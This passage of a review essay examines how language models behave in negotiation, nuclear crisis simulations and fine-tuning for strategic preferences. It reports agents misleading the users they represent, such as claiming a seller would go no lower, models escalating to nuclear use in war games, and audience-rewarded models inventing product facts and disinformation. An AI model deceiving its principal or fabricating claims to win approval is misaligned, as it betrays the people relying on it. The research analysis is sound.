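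The agents needed the user's guidance to achieve the gain. The gain was 7.0% when the simulated user gave advice only at the start, and it disappeared when the user replied only with phrases such as "I'll leave it to you". If the agents had bargained harder simply to please a user who was present, a user who gave no advice should have been enough.

In 14.3% of the negotiations with an active user, the agent also misled or wrongly pressured the person it represented. One agent urged its user to accept a price by claiming that the seller would go no lower, although the seller had never said so. Such behaviour suggests that the agents tend to push for a deal regardless of who benefits.

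An agent that serves both sides doesn't face this conflict. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain. After some pairs had agreed, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted. Both accepted 87% of the time. The revisions rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms that the pairs had overlooked. The same model did badly as a buyer in Microsoft's test, but here it could find out what two people wanted and combine their interests, which is much closer to what a helpful assistant learns to do than defending one side's price.

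Several findings count against a general tendency to concede. Models give way in one role but not in the other. In Liang and Xu's experiment, they also took an average of 2.98 rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical solution, whereas an agent eager to please should settle faster than the theoretical solution.

Poor opening offers are enough to explain some bad deals, without assuming that the model is agreeable. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes a small model buying an item listed at $275 with a target price of $209. It opened at $209, so any concession would take it over its target, and it eventually accepted $275. Only 3% of the model's opening offers were below its target, but further training in negotiation corrected this.

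Qian and colleagues list instruction tuning on cooperative conversations as one of three possible reasons for GPT-4o's generous offers, alongside a cautious, passive style and a learned tendency to avoid unequal results, but they tested none of the three. The stage-by-stage comparison described earlier would suit this question, with each Olmo 3 checkpoint selling the $225,000 house to the same scripted buyer. The two sides would exchange only numbers so that the base model could take part. The buyer has to follow a script because having two copies of a model negotiate with each other would hide any tendency they shared. If the sale price fell after preference tuning, moving the buyer's offers out of the user's position in the prompt would show whether the model had conceded because it was trained to please the user.

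## Does trained restraint hold in simulated conflicts?

In the best-known crisis simulation, GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline but escalated to the nuclear level in every game with one. Kenneth Payne, who ran the simulation, suspects that RLHF produced the caution and that the deadline overcame it. Several features of the games could also explain the change, and he had no base model for comparison. An older study included a base model, but its comparison also has problems.

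### Threats and the escalation ladder

In a crisis between two nuclear powers, unlike in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the worst outcome for each side is that neither yields. Suppose a state gains 1 point if it stands firm and the other yields, loses 1 if it yields and the other stands firm, and loses 10 if both stand firm. If both yield, it neither gains nor loses. If the other side stands firm with probability p, standing firm has an expected value of (1 − p) − 10p, and yielding has an expected value of −p. Standing firm is therefore better only when p is below 10%.

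A state that convinces its rival it won't yield has nearly won, and a reputation for holding back invites pressure. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, examined how states make their threats believable. Herman Kahn described crises as movement up and down an escalation ladder, a list of actions running from diplomatic protest to all-out nuclear war. Researchers who test language models use similar ladders to score each choice a model makes.

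### GPT-4 with and without post-training

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight nations, all run by copies of the same model. In each of 14 turns, every nation wrote a short private rationale and then chose up to three of 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. Nations could also send messages. The prompts did not reveal that the world was simulated. Even in the neutral scenario, which began without an attack, some nations had conflicting goals, such as regaining lost territory.

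The researchers gave each action a score: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. A nation's escalation score for a turn is the sum of its actions' scores. The table gives averages over ten simulations of the neutral scenario.

| Model | Violent actions | Nuclear actions | Escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
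| GPT-4-Base | 5.65% | 7.08% | 19.1 |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.00% | 0.21% | 20.9 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2.58% | 0.20% | 4.4 |

GPT-4 never used nuclear weapons in the three scenarios, while its base version used them about 20 times per simulation. GPT-3.5 scored as high as the base model despite its RLHF training. By the study's counts, nuclear attacks account for about 57% of the base model's score and 3% of GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5 took about twice as many actions as the base model, most of them much milder.

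Rivera and colleagues warn against comparing GPT-4-Base with the other models on equal terms. They expected it to answer less precisely because it had not been trained to follow instructions, and they report its results separately. Its context window was also shorter, so they had to leave past actions out of its prompt and give only a summary of their consequences.

The base model may have selected nuclear attacks without any preference for escalation. A model that picked at random from 27 actions would choose each one 3.7% of the time, so two nuclear options would produce a rate of 7.4%. One of the base model's rationales for a nuclear attack ended "We have it! Let's use it." That could as easily be a plausible continuation of careless text as a sign that the model preferred escalation. The comparison shows that post-training as a whole made GPT-4 far less likely to select nuclear attacks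 in this setting. It can't show how much of the change came from RLHF, from SFT, or from learning to take the task seriously.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and OpenAI models simulating such teams responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5's choices did not differ significantly from the experts' on 16 of 21 possible actions, GPT-4's on 10 and GPT-4o's on 9. All three models were more cautious than the experts in one respect, as they were more likely to favour holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let a new AI weapon select targets. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' choices.

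### GPT-5.2 under a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for 21 games in all. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement.

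The models chose their actions from a 30-step ladder. They saw only descriptions of the steps, but Payne assigned each one a value: −95 for complete surrender, 0 for returning to the starting positions, 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a limited nuclear strike, 850 for a threat to destroy cities and 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. The side that chose the higher step gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game.

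| | Games with no deadline | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, wins–losses | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2, wins–losses | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, wins–losses | 1–3 | 3–5 |
| GPT-5.2, median peak on the ladder | 175 | 900 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually said it would show restraint and did, and its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. With a deadline, it reached an escalation level of at least 450 in every game. In one game against Gemini, it announced a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional attack. Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold, but GPT-5.2 launched several tactical nuclear strikes on the next turn.

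GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose strategic nuclear war. Two of its games ended in strategic nuclear war because the simulation sometimes raises a nuclear-level action by one to three steps to represent accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen levels 725 and 950 in these games. In its reasoning for choosing level 725, it limited the strikes to military targets and avoided population centres.

Payne proposes that RLHF gave GPT-5.2 "a *high threshold*" for escalation instead of an absolute prohibition, because raters reward diplomatic and harmless answers. On this view, the prospect of certain defeat pushed the model over the threshold, but its training still influenced which targets it chose and where it stopped. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this, since the training details are secret and a different base model could also explain the restraint.

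Results from the other two models make the idea harder to accept as a general account of RLHF. Claude and Gemini are also post-trained chat models, yet Claude's median peak was about 850 with or without a deadline, and Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war once. No model chose any of the ladder's eight concessions, even when losing, though training for agreeableness might be expected to produce at least a symbolic one. However, the rules discouraged concessions by giving territory to whichever side escalated further.

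### Is the deadline changing the model or the game?

A deadline can make escalation the better strategy for a player with no trained restraint. In the final turn, as in the last round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the other player can no longer punish an attack. In Payne's deadline games, the state with more territory at the end won, so a state that was behind had little to lose by escalating.

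Suppose that on the last turn such a state has a 5% chance of winning if it holds back and a 50% chance if it strikes, but striking carries a 20% risk of all-out war. If all-out war is no worse than any other defeat, striking is better. Holding back is better only if the additional harm of all-out war is more than 2.25 times (0.45/0.20) the difference in value between winning and losing. Payne notes that his code doesn't specify exactly what the players should maximise, so each model had to weigh that harm for itself. The games without a deadline also had a limit of 40 turns, which the models were told about, but only two games lasted that long.

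The deadline games also used different scenarios. In one, a side that hesitated faced "total annihilation", and in another, defeat meant the end of the nation's independence. Payne recognises that his design can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenarios' content.

| Scenario | Deadline | What is at stake | GPT-5.2's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance test | None | Allies' confidence | 125–250 |
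| Power transition | None | Global standing | 175–450 |
| Resource race | 15 turns | All of a mineral concession | 450–725 |
| Standoff | 12 turns | A vital territory | 850–950 |
| Regime survival | 20 turns | The nation's independence | 725–1,000 |
| First strike | 15 turns | National survival | 950–1,000 |

GPT-5.2 escalated beyond its usual level in the resource race, which didn't threaten the nation's survival, so talk of annihilation can't fully explain its escalation. It escalated further in the two scenarios that threatened the nation's survival, but it reached similar peaks in the standoff, which had no such threat.

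In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, 76 crisis scenarios with five possible responses. They compared otherwise identical questions with and without sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised a strategic nuclear strike as an option. With the added sentences, GPT-5.2 chose nuclear threats or nuclear use only 4.2 percentage points more often. The largest increase was 8.3 points, for DeepSeek. Wording alone therefore seems unlikely to explain GPT-5.2's jump in Payne's games. But these were single decisions with no opponent to respond, and pressure might build up over many turns.

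The benchmark results also give a reason to worry about Payne's sample. Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, and on average a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of questions. For 24% of questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Payne's sample has only one game per pairing and scenario, so it can't show this variation.

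GPT-5.2's reversal is based on 12 games against other models, of which it won six. If those six wins had fallen at random, the four games without a deadline would all have gone the same way about 6% of the time. The change in its escalation is harder to attribute to chance. It reached 450 in all eight games with a deadline, but only once in six appearances without one, counting a game against itself as two. The mix of opponents also differed, with GPT-5.2 facing Claude in three of the four games without a deadline and Gemini in five of the eight with one. But against Claude alone, its record went from 0–3 without a deadline to 3–0 with one.

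### Objectives and training text

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, came closest to repeating Payne's experiment but got a different result. They put two nuclear-armed nations in a border crisis and let the AI players set their own aims. The players avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

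League and Dawson suggest that escalation depends more on the game's objective than on the model's disposition. That would fit the explanation that models follow instructions literally when they play economic games. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players could propose any move instead of choosing from a menu. They admit they don't know which difference from Payne's design mattered.

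They also quote a rival explanation from Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who argue that models' training text contains much about coercion and deterrence and comparatively little about de-escalation. Rivera and colleagues had suggested much the same. If this is right, the tendency to escalate comes from pretraining, regardless of how much post-training then restrains it.

### The same decision in Japanese

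Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same decision in different languages. Each model advised a nuclear-armed state in the last round, after nine scripted rounds of escalation. The state's opponent had no nuclear weapons, so a launch guaranteed victory without retaliation. The prompt described an academic game, set winning as the goal and didn't mention civilians or ethics. Each model made the decision 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

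When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese runs. When its side was already certain to win, it launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs. Language made little difference when launching was the only way to avoid defeat (97% in English and 90% in Japanese). Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less often in Japanese when it was winning, but it launched every time in French and Portuguese, so using a language other than English does not always produce restraint.

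GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every language and situation. In English, it launched in all 30 runs where it was winning comfortably, so its restraint can fail without the threat of defeat. The safety of the attack, the instruction to win or the presentation as a game may have been enough to overcome it.

Touchent then told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in, using the situation in which it was already winning.

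| Language of the prompt | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| Japanese | 80% launched | 7% launched |

The language of the reasoning had the larger effect. The scenario was in English both times, so a faulty translation can't explain the fall in launch rate from 93% to 37%. The instruction itself also mattered, since telling Claude to analyse the problem in English raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%.

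Claude mentioned moral costs and lost lives more often when reasoning in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese text carries stronger associations with the human consequences of nuclear weapons, which would make pretraining the source of the restraint. Safety training that worked differently in each language could produce the same pattern. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations without earlier checkpoints.

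### A test that could separate the explanations

Touchent's format would allow a better test of Payne's idea, because a scripted history followed by one decision is simple enough for a base model. A researcher could give every Olmo 3 checkpoint the same crisis and vary whether the prompt includes a deadline, survival wording or an instruction to win. Each combination would need many runs and several wordings. The opponent's past moves would be the same in every run, which was impossible in Payne's live games.

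If preference tuning sets a high threshold for escalation, the tuned checkpoint should escalate much less than the SFT checkpoint when there is no deadline, and the gap should shrink when there is one. If the deadline works by changing the best strategy, both checkpoints should respond to it, and the response should weaken when the losing side keeps its territory instead of losing everything. If survival wording or the instruction to win causes the escalation, adding it should increase escalation even without a deadline.

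## Can further training choose a model's strategic behaviour?

A few hundred examples are enough to change how a finished chat model plays games. Researchers have used their own training to make models more selfish, more cooperative or less averse to risk. The models usually behaved as intended in tasks that resembled the training, but sometimes departed from the intended preferences in other tasks. Rewarding models for pleasing an audience or closing deals also produced unintended behaviour.

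### Training GPT-4o on two utility functions

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) first tested GPT-4o in a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. GPT-4o cooperated as first mover in 97% of trials and reciprocated cooperation in 98%, almost regardless of the payoffs. People cooperated as first mover 30% of the time and reciprocated 31% of the time, and did so more often when the payoff from cooperating was higher. GPT-4o still cooperated at a high rate when the prompt described it as purely self-interested, so the researchers changed the model instead.

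They trained one version to be self-interested and another to be moral. Both maximise

U(x) = (1 − κ) × (own expected points if the other player acts as people usually do) + κ × (own expected points if the other player also uses x)

where x is a complete strategy for both roles. The second term expresses Kant's idea that people should follow only rules they would want everyone to follow, and κ is its weight. The self-interested version has κ = 0 and the moral version κ = 0.5.

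One of the training examples gives each player 81 points for mutual cooperation and 38 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 90 and a lone cooperator 34. These figures hold if a player is equally likely to move first or second.

| Strategy | Points against typical people | Points if both use it | Moral score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first, repay cooperation | 49.7 | 81 | **65.3** |
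| Cooperate first, exploit cooperation | **51.2** | 62 | 56.6 |
| Always defect | 49.4 | 38 | 43.7 |

The self-interested version should exploit a cooperator, and the moral version should cooperate in return. Each version learned from 400 such examples, all with different payoffs, which explained the reasoning and gave the best strategy. The training was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), without human comparisons, on a model that had already been through RLHF.

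Lu and colleagues then tested both versions on the same game and on trust and ultimatum games in which each player had only two options.

| Decision | People | GPT-4o | Self-interested | Moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma: repay cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Trust game: send money | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Trust game: return money | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Ultimatum game: offer an equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
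| Ultimatum game: accept an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

In the game used for training, the self-interested version exploited every cooperator. The receiver in the trust game faces much the same choice, but this version returned money in more than half of the trials. At one payoff setting, it returned money 82% of the time, even though this meant giving up 40 points.

The results were worse in the ultimatum game, a new game in which training made GPT-4o less likely to choose the option with the higher utility. The lowest offer gave the responder 15 points and rejecting it left them with 10, so accepting had the higher utility under both utility functions. GPT-4o accepted this offer 54% of the time before the training. Afterwards, the self-interested version never accepted it and the moral version accepted it in 2% of trials.

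### Moral dilemmas and prices

Lu and colleagues next asked about self-driving cars that must sacrifice either their passengers or a larger number of pedestrians. GPT-4o and both trained versions always judged it moral to sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians, but they differed on which car they would buy. The table gives their average willingness to buy on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Car and passenger | People | GPT-4o | Self-interested | Moral |
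|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves the most lives, with a family member | 27 | 66 | 20 | 66 |
| Saves the most lives, with a coworker | 37 | 71 | 88 | 67 |
| Protects its passengers, with a family member | 46 | 14 | 0 | 7 |

The self-interested version was much less willing to buy the life-saving car when a family member would be inside, which Lu and colleagues interpret as self-interest. But a self-interested buyer should want the protective car, and this version's willingness to buy that car was zero. The moral version treated family and coworkers alike, as its formula would suggest, but GPT-4o had nearly done so without the training.

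The third test was a pricing game between two firms, with prompts adapted from Fish and colleagues' study of collusion. The competitive price was 1.47 and the joint-monopoly price 1.93. In each pairing, both firms used the same model for 300 rounds, and the table gives average prices over the last 20.

| Model running both firms | Told to protect long-run profit | Told that undercutting raises sales |
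|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Self-interested | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The moral version charged the least, and Lu and colleagues regard its below-competitive price as consistent with Kantian preferences. But the utility function implies a price above the competitive level. Its second term is the profit a firm would earn if its rival charged the same price, which is highest at the monopoly price. With the study's demand formula and κ = 0.5, two such firms would settle at about 1.71 in a single period. The function doesn't include customers, so although the low prices may be good for them, those prices must come from something else the model learned, perhaps a general association between morality and moderation. Chance could also account for some of the differences, since there were only three runs for each pairing and prompt.

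### Setting an exact attitude to risk

Buchanan and Foster came closer to their target, in a narrower task. They had measured a risk aversion β of 0.0091 in Llama 3.1 8B and wanted to replace it with a value of their choosing. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated how far apart the logits for the two answers should be:

target gap = κ(Δμ − β*ΔR)

Here β* is the chosen risk aversion, Δμ and ΔR are the differences in return and risk, and κ is the strength of the response, as in the earlier measurements (unrelated to the moral weight above). Training reduced the squared difference between the actual gap and this target, so it adjusted the model's scores directly instead of having the model imitate written answers.

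They trained one version with β* = 0.0001, which is almost risk-neutral, and one with β* = 0.0045. On portfolios not used in training, the measured values were 0.000087 and 0.00456. In the earlier choice between a 6% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 10% return with a standard deviation of 30%, these estimates imply that the original Llama would take the riskier option 46% of the time, the nearly risk-neutral version 98% and the other version 51%.

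Both versions also became better at treating identical portfolios alike. When the researchers added a third, clearly worse portfolio, the nearly risk-neutral version was slightly more consistent than the original Llama (0.95 against 0.92 on the earlier 0-to-1 scale), but the other version was less consistent (0.80).

The test used new portfolios but the same kind of question, and the model answered with a single token. The original Llama's risk aversion almost disappeared when the same numbers appeared in a compact list, so the trained values also need testing in other formats. The results also don't show whether a model trained this way would be equally cautious about insurance, or after reasoning at length.

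### Cooperation learned in one game

The authors of *The Memory Curse* tried to transfer a style of reasoning instead of a utility function. Liu, Li and colleagues collected explanations that models had written in the public goods game, kept those that dwelt on long-term consequences, and fine-tuned Mistral 7B on them. They then had copies of the tuned model play four games. These are the cooperation rates with 80 past rounds visible:

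| Game | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods (used in training) | 50% | 100% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 85% | 100% |
| Trust game | 35% | 100% |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 17% | 96% |

The Traveler's Dilemma and the Prisoner's Dilemma used different labels for the cooperative choice, so the model had not simply learned to repeat one label. Transfer to the Traveler's Dilemma was less reliable than it appears from the last row, because 12% to 25% of runs collapsed into low claims when 5, 20 or 40 rounds were visible.

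It is less certain that the model learned to think ahead and carried this over to other games. The researchers selected explanations by their reasoning and ignored the final move, but 98% of the selected explanations ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate in anything that looks like a social dilemma. A control trained on equally cooperative explanations without the long-term reasoning would help to distinguish these possibilities. The games between copies can't distinguish them, because a model that always cooperated would score 100% there, even though it would lose badly to a partner that always defects.

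Reinforcement learning can also change a model's strategic behaviour. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi had a model play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and rewarded it for moral play, defined either by a rule about the action or by the consequences for both players. This training could undo a selfish strategy the model learned earlier, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games. The rewards came from a formula applied to the actual moves, not from a reward model.

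### Rewarding what an audience prefers

When the reward is an audience's approval, the developer doesn't fully control what the model learns. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two messages from the same source text. Twenty simulated people, all GPT-4o mini with different personal profiles, commented on the messages and each chose one. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the message that the majority preferred and the reasoning that had produced it.

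A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the simulated people's comments. Like RLHF, it used comparisons to determine which answers the model learned to give, but it had no separate reward model.

The next table shows the results of training with text feedback. The second column is the share of contests the trained model won against its original version, so 50% means no gain. The last column is the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged as misrepresenting a product or spreading disinformation.

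| Task | Model | Contests won | Flagged messages, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Flagged messages became more common in five of the six cases, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description gave no material. In a post about a bombing, it changed the death toll from 78 to 80. Populist language in campaign statements also increased, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama.

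El and Zou emphasise relative increases, such as 188.6% for Qwen's disinformation on social media. That increase is real, from about 17 messages in 1,024 to 49. But the 39.6% increase in Qwen's misleading sales pitches amounts to about four more messages, and it brought almost no extra sales. Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate, so winning an audience doesn't always require deception.

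The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the personal profiles with demographic facts such as age and income, the trained models still won more contests, and misleading sales pitches and populism again increased, but disinformation in campaign statements did not increase on average.

Real people responded to the sales training much as the simulated customers had. They preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). However, El and Zou did not train a model on real customers' choices, and real customers may know enough to reject a false claim. Training a model on randomly chosen messages would also help, by showing how much of the increase came from the audience's preferences and how much from the extra fine-tuning.

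The incentives resemble a social dilemma. A seller gains by training its model when its rival does not. If both train equally well, each goes back to winning half the contests, and customers hear more misleading pitches.

### Rewarding deals

A reward can also miss the goal when a program computes it. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* describes how its authors taught Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to bargain over consumer goods. SFT on negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1 came first, followed by GRPO with GPT-4.1 as the opponent. The reward in the second stage was

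R = 0.5 × (valid format + working commands + consistent offers) + share of the surplus

with each term between 0 and 1. The last term was zero if there was no deal, but also if the model accepted a deal at a loss. Walking away from a bad offer therefore earned no more on that term than accepting it.

SFT made the models hold out for better terms. Before SFT, the 14-billion-parameter seller closed 97% of its negotiations with GPT-4.1 in which a profitable deal was possible. After SFT it closed only 49%, but it took more than half of the surplus in those deals. Reinforcement learning raised the deal rate to 99%, but the seller's share of the surplus fell back to 40%, about the same as before SFT.

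Closing more deals was a reasonable trade for this seller. It averaged about 38% of the available surplus per negotiation before any training, at most about 34% after SFT (using the top of the reported range for its share), and 40% at the end. The smaller model's results as a buyer are harder to justify. After SFT it closed 70% of negotiations and took 41% of the surplus in those deals, an average of 28% across all negotiations. Reinforcement learning cut its share per deal to 20%, so it would have averaged less than it did after SFT even if it had closed every deal.

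The authors attribute the loss of selectivity to the zero reward for walking away. That fits the seller's result, but it can't fully explain the buyer's, because the reward also included the buyer's share of the surplus, which fell by half. The other parts of the reward, or training against a single opponent, may have contributed.

The reward did not penalise losses, which may also have led the smaller model to make unprofitable deals again. When no profitable deal existed, the model as seller still made a deal 4% of the time before training and 0.5% after SFT. After reinforcement learning, the rate returned to 4% against GPT-4.1 and reached 6.5% against o3-mini, which was not used in training. The benefits of SFT also carried over to o3-mini. The smaller model's share as buyer rose from 11% to 36% against it, but fell back to 12% after reinforcement learning.

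### Effects on other abilities

Fine-tuning for strategic behaviour doesn't have to damage a model's other abilities. Liu, Li and colleagues found that Mistral's score on a test of school mathematics rose by 2.3 percentage points, with little change in general knowledge or coding. Lu and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model's short factual answers stayed about as accurate as GPT-4o's, and that it better resisted prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. In the ethical-answers experiment, by contrast, another version of Mistral became much less accurate at unrelated tasks. The training data and methods differed in many ways, so each trained model needs its own checks.

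### Whose preferences should an agent have?

Someone who delegates decisions to a model can't specify a preference for every case in advance. Buchanan and Foster point out that the model's defaults then apply in the remaining cases, and that if many people use the same model, its risk preference can affect a whole market. They propose that users choose the preference, train it into the model and check the result on new decisions. This works best for a choice such as how to invest one's own savings, where the person who sets the risk also bears most of it. Few users can fine-tune a model, though, so in practice the developer's default will often apply.

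Letting users choose a model's behaviour is not enough when that behaviour can harm other people. The demand formula in Lu and colleagues' pricing game implies that two firms would together earn about 66 per round if both charged GPT-4o's average price under the long-run-profit prompt, but only 57 if both charged the moral version's average price. Firms therefore have a reason to reject the model that is better for their customers. A campaign or shop that gains from its model's false claims has a similar incentive.

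Developers and governments can limit such choices. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job because of its political content. They found no comparable restriction on training a model to sell, although US consumer law prohibits deceptive sales practices whether a person or a model writes the pitch.
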